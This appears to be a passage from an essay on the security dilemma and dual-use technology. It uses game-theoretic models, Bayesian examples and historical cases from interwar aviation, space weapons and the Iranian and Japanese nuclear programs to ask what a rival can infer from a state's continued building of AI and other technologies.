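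Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead, and he gives examples from AI policy. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The ban did not become law. Abiri argues that giving up safety rules fails even as security policy, because rivals catch up within months and the dangers remain. He thinks the belief survives because companies want to avoid accountability and simple stories appeal to politicians.

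The quotations don't show that the companies were insincere, since a company can honestly fear a rival whose existence also helps its lobbying. To the extent that commercial interests explain such claims, the motive is neither the state's security nor the state's greed. But other governments that hear talk of winning a race may take it as a statement of the state's own intentions.

### Companies that set the pace

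Armed forces have followed private industry before. The US War Department did not decide how fast the country electrified in the years before the First World War. Ding and Dafoe report that an electrician-sergeant in the US Army then earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100, so the army struggled to keep its electricians. The army also preferred direct current at its coastal forts, but it switched to alternating current because commercial power systems had done so.

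Commercial competition also drives AI development. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) describes the leading companies, which are American and Chinese, as being in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, and warns that it is misleading to see this as a contest between nations. The companies build what they expect to profit from, and the total may be far more than any government would have chosen.

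It may even be more than the economy can use profitably. In the earlier example of two states with equal civilian value, each stopped at 32 units, where another unit was worth exactly what it cost. That assumed that someone was weighing costs and benefits for the whole country. A company cares about what a unit earns for the company, and part of those earnings may come from customers it takes away from a competitor. Suppose each unit earns 2 more than it is worth to the economy for this reason. The companies then build until

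14 − 0.25*x* = 4, or *x* = 40.

These 40 units are 8 more than is good for the economy and 14 more than the country needs against a rival with 32. Competition can also lead companies to build too little. If competitors quickly copy each advance, so that a unit earns its builder 2 less than it is worth to the economy, the companies stop at 24. The country then has 2 fewer units than the 26 it needs, and the government must decide whether to pay for more.

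Companies can also go too fast because others bear part of the risk. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which AI work gets cheaper much faster than people's ability to check it grows. A company may then find it profitable to use systems that nobody has verified, even though society bears part of the harm when they fail. This result is theoretical and doesn't measure how often companies behave this way.

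Governments also play a part in this development. Moon and Yeon see "deep and wide state intervention" in the technology rivalry between China and the United States. *US-China Technology Competition and the Drive to Shape the Future*, from Tracking People's Daily, reports that the recommendations for China's next five-year plan put even more weight on growth through innovation. The Bennett School essay adds that leaving a technology to the market is as much a policy choice as directing it. A government that could slow its companies but decides not to has accepted the amount of development that results, even if it never chose that amount.

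Glaser's terms apply to states, so a company's pursuit of market share is neither a security motive nor a greedy one in his sense. But a government may have its own reasons for letting the companies continue, which can include any of the other motives in the table.

| Driver | Motive it expresses | What would make it stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Future military strength** | Security, although a greedy state planning a later war has the same reason to build | Confidence that no dangerous rival will emerge, or evidence that civilian industry adds little to military strength |
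| **Uncertainty about how much is enough** | Security | Better knowledge of the requirement, or evidence that further building provokes rivals. For offensive realists, only dominance of the region |
| **Status** | Usually neither, but greedy if the state wants obedience from others | Winning the contest, or finding that nobody is impressed |
| **Domestic interests** | Neither | Voters or officials who refuse the subsidies and exemptions |
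| **Competition between companies** | Neither | Lower expected profits, or limits set by governments |

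## What can a rival infer from a state that keeps building?

A state that keeps building after it is safe may want money or status, or it may want its neighbors' territory. A rival can infer the motive from how much the state builds only if security-seeking and greedy states would build different amounts. If both would build the same amount, the rival could count every missile and data center and still learn nothing about the state's motives.

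Uncertainty about a rival's motives is different from uncertainty about its technical progress. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study states that are unsure of each other's technical capability. Allied scientists in the Second World War had little doubt about Nazi Germany's aims, but they didn't know how close it was to an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. With commercial technology, by contrast, a rival may know roughly how advanced the products are, because companies advertise what they can do, but not know what the government wants them for.

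### How behavior reveals motives

In Glaser's theory, a rival can learn most from a state's arms when security-seeking and greedy states have reason to choose differently, as when defensive arms protect a country well and are useless for invasion. A state that wants to reassure a rival may therefore have to do something a greedy state would not. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, lists four military steps that realists have suggested: cutting forces, passing up an easy chance to expand, signing an arms control agreement, and buying defensive weapons even where offensive ones would be more efficient. Each can serve as a costly signal, an act that reveals a state's motives because a state with other motives would lose too much by doing it.

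A rival can learn from a promise or action that would hurt a dishonest state, even if it may do an honest one no harm. For example, a leader who publicly vows to defend an island will look weak if he backs down, so he has reason to avoid the vow only if he is bluffing. An honest state can rarely reassure a rival without harming itself. If it disarms to calm one neighbor, it becomes weaker against all the others. Voters are also less likely to punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint toward a disliked rival than for backing down from a threat. Yoder concludes that it is harder for a state to show that it is harmless than that it is ready to fight.

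The political scientist Andrew Kydd was more optimistic. In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing: Why Security Seekers Do Not Fight Each Other* (1997), he argued that states that want only security can usually make this known, so two of them are unlikely to go to war by mistake. Some of the evidence comes from things other than a state's weapons. A government that advocates peace to its own voters may lose office if it turns aggressive, and a strong state that leaves weak neighbors alone is passing up gains that a greedy state would take.

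Kydd (2000) argued in *Trust, Reassurance and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states are. He applied this idea to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who told the United Nations in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops and withdraw tank divisions and river-crossing units from Eastern Europe. An army that plans only to defend its own territory has little need to move tanks across rivers in other countries.

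The cuts also saved money for a struggling economy, and some American officials suspected that Moscow only wanted a pause before resuming the arms race. That became harder to believe a year later, after Gorbachev had let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe. The tanks had clearly earned the Soviet Union no income, whereas a government that gives up a profitable technology to reassure a rival loses income.

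### When a signal separates the two kinds of state

Kydd models reassurance as a two-round game in which two players choose simultaneously in each round whether to cooperate. If its partner cooperates, a benign player prefers to cooperate too, while a hostile player prefers to exploit the partner. Players know their own type but not their partner's. Kydd uses "trust" to mean the probability that the partner is benign.

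Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, had people play this game for money. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner, 33 cents if neither cooperated, and nothing if its partner exploited it. For a hostile player, the first two amounts were swapped. The first round had the same payoffs multiplied by the stakes, *s*, which ranged from 0.2 to 2.

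Suppose two players each see a one-in-three chance that the other is benign. If they played only the second round, a benign player would not cooperate, because cooperating would earn it 33 cents on average and refusing would earn 44. The first round gives it a chance to show that it is benign.

A hostile player that refuses to cooperate in the first round earns 33*s* cents more in that round than one that pretends to be benign. If it pretends, it can exploit a benign partner in the second round and earn an extra 67 cents, but it has only a one-in-three chance of having such a partner. Pretending is therefore worth about 22 cents, and the hostile player shows its hand at once if

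33*s* > 22, or *s* > 2/3.

A benign player that cooperates in the first round gains 33*s* cents if its partner is benign and loses 33*s* if not. With two chances in three of a hostile partner, that is an average loss of 11*s*. In return it has a one-in-three chance of earning 67 cents more in the second round, again worth 22 cents. It cooperates if

11*s* < 22, or *s* < 2.

When the stakes are between 2/3 and 2, benign players cooperate and hostile ones don't, so each player knows after one round whether the other is benign or hostile. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. With lower stakes hostile players sometimes pretend to be benign, and with higher stakes nobody cooperates. Kydd proved that suitable stakes exist however little the players trust each other, but the range can become very narrow. If the chance of a benign partner is one in ten, the same arithmetic gives a range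 of only 0.2 to 0.25, so two governments that deeply distrust each other would need a lot of luck to find it.

In the laboratory, 321 people, almost all undergraduates, played the game repeatedly. As Kydd predicted, benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate. At the lowest stakes, benign players accounted for less than 60 percent of first-round cooperation, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was benign. At the highest stakes, their share was nearly 85 percent, but they cooperated much less often.

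The players also cooperated far less than the theory implies. When the chance of a benign partner was one in three, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at moderate stakes. The players were students playing for small sums, so the results may not carry over to governments. But Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favored cooperation, and they told players the odds that a partner was benign, which real states don't know about their rivals.

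Other research also suggests that costly signals reassure people less than their cost would justify. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) questions the assumption that the meaning of a costly signal is obvious. People tend to discount signals that conflict with what they already believe about the sender. *Quick on the Draw*, a study of negativity bias among Americans, found that benign and hostile signals of equal strength affect people's inferences about a state differently.

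### A greedy state in the model

Kydd's result depends on an assumption that may not hold for dual-use technology. In his game, both types lose the same amount if a partner exploits them, and only the hostile type gives up anything by not exploiting the partner, so benign players are always more willing to cooperate. But if the technology is profitable, a security-seeking state may lose a great deal by holding back.

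The earlier model of two states choosing how much to build can show this with one added assumption. Each unit of capability is worth an extra 2 to a greedy state because it makes expansion easier. Like the model's other numbers, the 2 is invented.

If the technology is a pure weapon and the rival has 12 units, the state's requirement is 16 and a security-seeking state builds 12. A greedy state goes on until the added safety and the gain from expansion together equal the cost:

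(16 − *x*) + 2 = 4, so *x* = 14.

A rival that knows the requirement can see that 14 is too many. It could still be wrong about the state's motives, because a nervous security-seeking state that put its own requirement at 18 would also build 14. But the rival knows its own forces, so it can judge roughly how much a frightened neighbor would need. Chamberlain made this kind of judgment about Germany in 1939.

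With a dual-use technology whose civilian value is 12 − 0.25*x*, a security-seeking state builds 32. Both kinds of state are then well above their security requirement, so safety drops out of the calculation, and the greedy state continues until

(12 − 0.25*x*) + 2 = 4, so *x* = 40.

Greed now leads a state to build 8 extra units instead of 2. The civilian value of each additional unit falls slowly, so a small extra motive leads the state to build many more. If the rival knew exactly what the technology was worth to the other state's economy, it could detect greed more easily than it could with pure weapons.

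But a security-seeking state with a slightly more productive economy, where civilian value is 14 − 0.25*x*, builds until

14 − 0.25*x* = 4, so *x* = 40.

A state that isn't greedy but earns more from the technology can end up with exactly as many units as a greedy state. The two would also react in the same way if the cost of a unit changed or if the rival built more. To tell them apart, the rival must know how much the state earns from the technology. An error of 2 in 12, or about 17 percent, in its estimate for the first unit is enough to hide the greed completely. Few governments can estimate another country's returns on a new technology that closely.

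Yoder compares a similar problem to an equation with two unknowns. China's claims in the South China Sea, for example, could be motivated by natural resources, military power, control over shipping or national pride. The United States cares little about the islands' resources but a great deal about control over shipping, so American officials can't judge how threatening the claims are without knowing the motive. A state with threatening aims has a strong incentive to name a harmless one, as Germany did in the 1930s when it told Britain and France that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans.

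Dual-use technology also leaves a rival unsure whether its purpose is civilian or military, a doubt that ordinary weapons don't raise. Kot points out that this adds to the older doubt about whether a capability is meant for offense or defense.

A rival might look for construction that loses money. The greedy state's fortieth unit earns the economy 2 and costs 4, and its last 8 units lose 8 in total. A security seeker with the better economy would lose nothing on the same 8 units. But the companies in the earlier example, which took customers from one another, also built 40 units when only 32 were worth their cost to the economy, so the rival would need to find out who was bearing the losses. If private investors put up their own money, they presumably expected a profit. If the treasury covers the losses year after year, the explanation may be greed, but it may also be prestige or a senator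 protecting a local factory.

### How far should a rival change its mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives a way to measure how much the building reveals. Let *g* be the rival's initial estimate of the chance that a state is greedy. Let *h* be the chance that a greedy state builds heavily, and *q* the chance that a security-seeking state does. After seeing heavy building, the rival's new estimate should be

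*gh* / (*gh* + (1 − *g*)*q*).

The numbers below are hypothetical. The rival initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the state is greedy, and greedy states build heavily 90 percent of the time.

Imagine 1,000 such states. Of these, 300 are greedy, and 270 of the greedy ones build heavily whether or not the technology is profitable. If the technology is a pure weapon, perhaps only 20 percent of the 700 security-seeking states, or 140, build heavily. The chance that a heavy builder is greedy is then 270 in 410, or 66 percent. If the technology is also profitable, perhaps 85 percent of the security-seeking states, or 595, build heavily, and the chance falls to 270 in 865, or 31 percent.

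| | **Pure weapon: 20% of security seekers build heavily** | **Dual-use: 85% of security seekers build heavily** |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival's initial estimate of greed** | 30% | 30% |
| **After heavy building** | 66% | 31% |
| **After restraint** | 5% | 22% |
| **Share of all states that show restraint** | 59% | 13.5% |

In the dual-use case, heavy building barely raises the rival's suspicion. The rival would need about 26 independent observations of heavy building to become as suspicious as it would be after one in the pure-weapon case. Watching the same state for 26 years would not be enough, because the profits that explain its building one year also explain it the next.

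This helps a security-seeking state, which can build for profit without looking much more dangerous than before. It helps a greedy state even more, because if it had bought pure weapons, the rival would have put the chance that it is greedy at 66 percent. The rival instead puts that chance at about 30 percent, which is too high to ignore but doesn't justify treating the state as an enemy.

Restraint also reassures the rival less when the technology is dual-use. In the pure-weapon case, 590 of the 1,000 states hold back and only 30 of those are greedy, so the rival's estimate that a state is greedy falls to 5 percent if that state holds back. In the dual-use case, the same 30 greedy states are among only 135 that hold back, so the estimate falls only to 22 percent. In the earlier example from Fearon's model, a security-seeking state armed if it saw more than a 13 percent chance that the other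 side was greedy. With that threshold, a security-seeking rival that saw restraint would still arm in the dual-use case but not in the pure-weapon case.

### What restraint costs

Security-seeking states hold back less often in the dual-use case because they give up more by doing so. With pure weapons, a security-seeking state wants to stop at 12 units anyway, so it gives up nothing by stopping there, while a greedy state that copies it gives up 2. This makes restraint an ideal signal in the pure-weapons case.

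Now suppose the rival will count a state as restrained only if it stops at 32 units of the dual-use technology. How much a state would lose by stopping there depends on both its motives and its economy.

| **State** | **Units it would like to build** | **Cost of stopping at 32** |
|---|---|---|
| **Security-seeking, civilian value 12 − 0.25*x*** | 32 | 0 |
| **Security-seeking, civilian value 14 − 0.25*x*** | 40 | 8 |
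| **Greedy, civilian value 12 − 0.25*x*** | 40 | 8 |
| **Greedy, civilian value 14 − 0.25*x*** | 48 | 32 |

A security-seeking state with the more productive economy gives up 8 in value to look restrained, as much as a greedy state with the less productive one. If the security-seeking state's economy were more productive still, with a civilian value of 16 − 0.25*x*, it would want 48 units and would have to give up 32 in value, four times as much as that greedy state. Kydd's condition would then fail, because the trustworthy state would be less willing to cooperate than the untrustworthy one.

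If the rival thinks the two civilian values in the table are equally likely whatever the state's motives, it learns nothing about those motives from seeing 40 units. Half of the greedy states and half of the security-seeking ones would build 40, so the rival's estimate stays at 30 percent. It does learn from seeing 32 or 48, because only a security-seeking state wants to stop at 32 and only a greedy one wants to reach 48. With more than two possible civilian values, those numbers would become ambiguous too.

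The claim that restraint reassures less is less certain than the claim that building proves less. The Bayes example assumes that 10 percent of greedy states hold back whether or not the technology is profitable. But greedy states also give up more by holding back when it is profitable, as the last row of the table shows, so fewer of them might do it. If only 1 percent did, restraint in the dual-use case would lower the estimated probability that a state is greedy to about 3 percent, which is more reassuring than in the pure-weapon case. Giving up a very profitable technology could then be a strong signal that few states send, much like cooperation at the highest stakes in the laboratory.

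A greedy state that is growing stronger has a further reason to hold back. Yoder argues that such a state often does best by cooperating while it is weak, because an open challenge would provoke opposition and slow its rise. In the early 2000s, China accepted many American-led rules and institutions, but some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have done the same, since good relations sustained its growth. A profitable technology strengthens the incentive to cooperate, because a state that seems harmless can keep buying parts and selling products abroad while its military potential grows.

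Yoder mentions that a rival can put up limited opposition to a rising state however it behaves, so that a hostile one gains less by hiding its aims. Or the rival can pull back from a region and see what the other state does with its new freedom. Both are risky ways to learn a state's aims, since limited opposition may alienate a peaceful state and withdrawal gives a greedy one an opening.

A security-seeking state needs a signal that would take away a greedy state's chance to expand but leave an honest state's profits intact. The number of units alone can't provide this signal, because the two middle states in the table are willing to pay the same price as each other at every level of building.

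### Do states come in two kinds?

All of this assumes that states are either greedy or not. Some critics of this assumption think the theory pays too little attention to greedy states, and others think the line between the two kinds is in the wrong place.

In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), Randall Schweller argued that much of the realist theory of his day assumed that states want only to keep what they have, which he compared to a world of police officers with no robbers. If no state wanted to expand and everyone knew it, no state would have reason to be afraid and the security dilemma would disappear. But if some states do want to expand, their neighbors are right to arm, and the resulting conflict isn't a tragic misunderstanding. Schweller concluded that predatory states drive international conflict.

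Glaser replied in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that uncertainty is enough to create the dilemma. A state will protect itself if its neighbor might be greedy, even if no greedy state exists. In the Bayes example, if all 1,000 states wanted only security but each thought that 30 percent of the others were greedy, 200 would still build heavily in the pure-weapon case. Rivals would put the chance that each of these states was greedy at 66 percent. They would be wrong about all 200, although they had reasoned correctly from their beliefs.

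Kydd's work makes Schweller's objection harder to dismiss. If security-seeking states can usually identify one another, most remaining serious conflicts will involve a state that really is greedy. Dual-use technology weakens this part of the objection because it removes some of the signals that peaceful states could use to recognize each other. Schweller may be right that greedy states started most past wars, while Glaser is right that two peaceful states could still end up arming against each other over a profitable technology.

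Fearon's article *Two States, Two Types, Two Actions* (2011) is named after the simplifications in the usual account of the security dilemma. Zwetsloot recommends it for its short comparison of Fearon's framework with Glaser's. In Fearon's models of arming, whether a state attacks depends on what it would gain and lose by attacking. Many states that would never start a difficult war might take an easy victory. Italy stayed out of the Second World War for nine months, then attacked France in June 1940, when Germany had almost defeated the French.

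If a state's willingness to expand depends on how difficult expansion is, greed is a matter of degree. In the model, a state builds 4 more units for each additional 1 it gains per unit from expansion. A state that gains nothing builds 32 units, one that gains 0.5 builds 34, and one that gains 2 builds 40. A rival that sees 34 units instead of 32 could be facing a slightly greedy state or one with a slightly better economy, and slight greed may not matter much if conquest is difficult. It is more useful to ask how easy expansion would have to become before the other state attempted it.

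Fearon argues in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* that the expense of deterring an attack makes peace less valuable, even when neither state misjudges the other. Two governments could know each other's motives perfectly and still spend heavily on arms because neither can trust the other to keep an agreement, so reassurance would not help them. For such states, what a rival can infer from heavy building matters less than how the results could be used.

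Glaser accepts part of this. In his theory, a state's choices depend on its rival's motives, but also on the balance of power and the ease of attack. Even a state that was certain its rival wanted only security would still have to watch for changes. But Glaser gives motives more weight than Fearon does, because he thinks a state's beliefs about its rival's motives can decide whether it should compete or cooperate. His view is more plausible where defense is easy, because a state can then safely wait for evidence.

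Real states also have mixed motives. Japan's leaders in the 1930s feared that the United States would cut off their oil, and they also wanted an empire in Asia. In such cases, Glaser's advice for dealing with greedy states conflicts with his advice for dealing with insecure ones, because a buildup that deters a state from expanding also makes it more afraid, and concessions that reassure it make expansion easier. A rival that knew Japan had both motives would still not have known which one would determine its next move.

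A state can also be greedy about one thing and content with everything else. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarreled with Britain over several matters in the Western Hemisphere, and an observer in London could have concluded that it wanted to expand at Britain's expense. Yoder notes that these disputes mattered far more to Washington than to London, and that once they were settled in Washington's favor, the two countries' remaining aims were largely compatible. British officials who had treated every American demand as evidence of general greed would have prepared against the wrong country.

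Finally, a state's motives can change. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes how a state that feels less secure may come to value territory it had no use for before, such as a mountain range it could defend. Rivals that arm against it can therefore make it more eager to expand. *Endogenous Preferences, Credible Signaling, and the Security Dilemma* goes further, with a formal model in which a state's basic preferences depend on how others treat it. In this model, a peaceful state has a new reason to cooperate, even after a hostile act, because cooperation may turn a hostile government into a friendly one. Two peaceful states can still end up in conflict.

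Governments can also change for reasons unrelated to their rivals, so even good evidence about motives loses value over time. Gorbachev, for example, inherited an army that earlier Soviet leaders had built for their own purposes. If a security-seeking state has a 2 percent chance each year of turning greedy and staying that way, a rival that puts the chance of greed at 5 percent today should put it at about 22 percent in ten years. A greedy government would also inherit the data centers that a harmless predecessor had built for profit.

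## Which technologies make a state's purpose hardest to read?

Before a rival can judge whether a state is greedy, it has to work out which of the state's purchases are military. This is much harder for some technologies than for others. An outsider can tell a battleship from a cargo ship by its guns and armor, but a drone that photographs crops may be the same model that finds targets for artillery.

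Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), point out that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, and that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with a civilian use. Dual use alone therefore can't explain why states fail to agree on limits. Vaynman and Volpe focus on two properties that vary across technologies: distinguishability and integration.

### Telling uses apart and letting inspectors in

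How easily rivals can tell military technology from civilian technology depends partly on its appearance. Warships look unlike merchant ships, while some biological weapons agents are microscopic. It also depends on how long the military and civilian versions share a path of development, as bombs and reactor fuel do until the last steps. Where a state deploys the technology can also reveal its use. The time a state would need to convert the civilian version for war matters too, because a slow conversion gives rivals time to notice.

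Integration is how widely a technology is spread through a state's economy and armed forces. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection of it would reveal about other things. An inspector at a uranium plant learns a lot about uranium but almost nothing about the state's tanks. An inspector at a drone factory might see trade secrets, parts used in military drones outside the agreement, and which buildings to bomb in a war. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be the most integrated. A technology can also have many civilian uses but few military ones, or the reverse. For example, armed forces keep chemical weapons in a few specialized units, but the chemical industry supplies much of the economy.

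Together the two properties give four situations.

| | **Low integration** | **High integration** |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can tell uses apart** | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles since 1970. | Inspections would reveal too much, but states can check from a distance. Example: warships. |
| **Outsiders cannot tell uses apart** | States need close inspections but can usually afford to accept them. Example: nuclear technology. | The "dead zone". States need close inspections and can't afford them. Example: cyber weapons. |

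The dead zone also makes it harder for states to judge each other's motives, although Vaynman and Volpe wanted only to explain agreements. A security-seeking state has good reason to keep inspectors out of a highly integrated industry, so its refusal looks the same as a greedy state's.

### Why an honest state might refuse inspection

World military spending was about 2.2 percent of economic output in 2016, and most states would be better off if they all agreed to spend less. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they seldom do. A state could remove the fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation, by letting the other side inspect whatever it liked. With good enough monitoring, even a state's greed wouldn't matter, because the other side would catch any cheating early.

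Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. A visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also show how to attack the base. An agreement must therefore be transparent enough to deter cheating, but not so transparent that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

Their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. If we ignore the small difference in value between one period and the next, a state will keep its promise not to arm when

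[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. The state pays *k* for the attempt and gains *G* if it succeeds. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for good behavior, and the state loses it if its cheating is detected. The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right-hand side is the expected gain.

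Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 0.4. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the other side needs at least a 40 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent and nothing else changes, the other side needs a 95 percent chance. If inspections that detect more than 70 percent of attempts would reveal too many other secrets, a deal is possible in the first case but not the second.

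A large civilian industry can move a state from the first situation to the second, because a state with skilled engineers and working factories can arm faster. Coe and Vaynman give the example of nuclear technology, where more proficient states need closer monitoring. Civilian activity also hides attempts to arm, so without inspectors, the other side detects fewer of them. Both effects grow as the industry grows, even if the government never thinks about weapons.

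Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 shows how a rival can misread a state's resistance to inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that the programs continued. But Iraq had hidden them before, so the agencies concluded in 2002 that it was doing so again, and the United States invaded the next year.

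### What the record of arms control shows

To test their argument, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. The periods they studied run from 1520 to 2020, though all but one begin in 1840 or later. Five technologies changed so much that they appear twice, which makes 29 cases. Vaynman and Volpe rated distinguishability and integration as high or low in each case, then studied any agreements and negotiations. They found strong support for their argument in 23 cases and moderate support in one. The other five were neutral.

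Five cases fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, limits any of them, and it has no procedure for checking whether its members comply.

As space technology improved, peaceful spacecraft became harder to tell from weapons. In the 1960s American intelligence agencies expected to be able to tell harmless Soviet satellites from orbiting weapons, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did without inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft could approach a satellite either to repair it or to wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban. Inspections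 might have helped, but the administration thought they would reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space.

In June 1979, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were going badly, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range missiles. They were equally suspicious of each other in both negotiations, but they could identify a missile much more easily than an anti-satellite weapon. Hostility therefore can't fully explain why the anti-satellite talks failed.

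The coding still leaves room for doubt. A technology may look distinctive but convert quickly, so coders have to decide which feature matters more. They also know how the negotiations ended, which could influence their decision. The dead zone contains few cases, and not all of them are good tests. Vaynman and Volpe report that states considered limits on drones and cyber weapons but mention no such proposal for motor vehicles, so states may have reached no agreement on vehicles simply because nobody wanted one.

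The study also leaves out technologies that aren't weapons or weapon platforms in themselves. Vaynman and Volpe rate electricity, semiconductors, combustion engines and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated in their online appendix. They left these technologies out mainly because arms control is an effort to manage weapons. Including them would also have overstated the effect of technology, because it would have added many cases without agreements to the dead zone when states had little to gain from limiting these technologies in the first place. The study therefore covers few of the general-purpose technologies that a state is most likely to keep building for profit.

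### Airliners and bombers, 1932–34

Delegates from about sixty countries met in Geneva in February 1932 for the World Disarmament Conference. Many governments wanted to abolish bombers, but civil aviation made this difficult. Stanley Baldwin, a senior member of the British government, told Parliament that November that even if every air force disappeared, airliners could still be used as bombers. France proposed putting civil aviation under international control. A British draft of March 1933 would have abolished military aircraft only if states found an effective way to supervise civil ones, and it still allowed bombing for "police purposes" in remote regions. Germany walked out in October, and the conference wound down the following year.

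Airlines had civilian value because they carried mail and passengers. But most European airlines depended on subsidies, and a rival couldn't tell from their accounts why governments subsidized them. A government might have wanted faster contact with its colonies, national prestige or a reserve of trained pilots.

Outsiders could count a state's airliners and read their timetables, but they couldn't easily judge how fast the state could turn them into bombers or how well those bombers would perform. The Versailles treaty, for example, had banned Germany from having an air force. When the Nazi government built one anyway, it used the Junkers 52, an airliner and transport, as a makeshift bomber. It also gave Erhard Milch, a director of the airline Lufthansa, a senior post at the new air ministry.

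Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian fixed-wing aircraft as easy to tell apart from 1903 to 2020. That rating fits the later decades, when specialized bombers were far better than converted airliners. It fits poorly with the debates in Geneva, where delegates feared that an airline could serve as a reserve air force.

Inspectors in Germany faced a similar problem after the First World War, when the Allies told them to separate machinery for general use from machinery for weapons. According to the appendix by Vaynman and Volpe, many of the country's 7,000 factories could produce both military and commercial goods, and the firm Rhein-Metall made artillery under the guise of railway work.

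Coe and Vaynman explain why the great powers limited large warships between the wars but not aircraft or armies. Spies could check on shipyards, so the naval treaties needed no inspections, but broader limits would have required them. France insisted on inspections to be sure Germany remained weaker, while Britain resisted them because they might expose its military weaknesses.

According to *Long Term Deception* (2018), an article in an American intelligence journal, British officials accepted underestimates of German air strength for years, then switched to inflated estimates within months. Germany had first hidden its buildup and later exaggerated it. France, by contrast, had distrusted Germany since long before Hitler took power. The number of airliners probably had little effect on either country's view of German intentions.

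### Uranium and plutonium in Iran and Japan

The same enrichment or reprocessing plant can serve a civilian power program or a weapons program. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. Enrichment raises this share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors, and to about 90 percent for weapons. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a bomb. As Vaynman and Volpe report, American intelligence analysts wrote in 1963 that the early stages of a plutonium weapons program were almost indistinguishable from a peaceful program.

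The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 lets states without nuclear weapons enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, provided that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect their work. Vaynman and Volpe think that states accepted these terms because nuclear technology is isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage. But inspections put only nuclear secrets at risk, and they would also reassure the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

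In 2013, a civilian explanation for Iran's enrichment program seemed weak because the program was too small. Iran has one large nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and Russia supplies its fuel. A reactor of that size needs roughly 100,000 units of enrichment work a year, while the uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000. Iran had fewer than 20,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, including idle ones. The great majority were an early model that could do about one unit a year at most. About 1,000 were a newer model that could do several, but they stood idle. The program was therefore much too small to fuel the reactor but large enough to make material for a bomb. Iran said it planned to expand.

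The explanation became weaker still in 2021, when Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this material on June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. By the agency's yardstick of about 42 kilograms per bomb, that was enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Iran said it needed the material for medical isotopes, but the world's isotope makers together once used only about 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, and most have since switched to low-enriched uranium. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it could no longer verify the stockpile.

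Britain, France and Germany said there was no credible civilian reason for Iran to enrich uranium to 60 percent, but American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. It may have wanted the ability to build one quickly, or something to bargain with. None of this settles whether Iran is greedy. An Iranian government might want a bomb only for protection, since Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and the United States overthrew the governments of two of its neighbors in 2001 and 2003.

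Japan has a far larger surplus, about 44 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2024, according to the figures it reports to the IAEA. Nearly 9 tonnes were in Japan, and the rest was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so the plutonium in Japan alone would be enough for about a thousand. Plutonium from power reactors can be made into weapons, though less easily than the kind that bomb programs produce.

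Outsiders can estimate Japan's civilian need for plutonium quite well, because only a handful of its reactors burn plutonium fuel. Japan had planned for many more, and for a new type of reactor that would run on plutonium. The new type failed, and most of its ordinary reactors shut down after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The result resembles the earlier model, in which a state that expected large profits could be left with a surplus after the profits failed to appear. Japan still plans to use a huge reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, although by 2024 the plant's owner had postponed completion 27 times.

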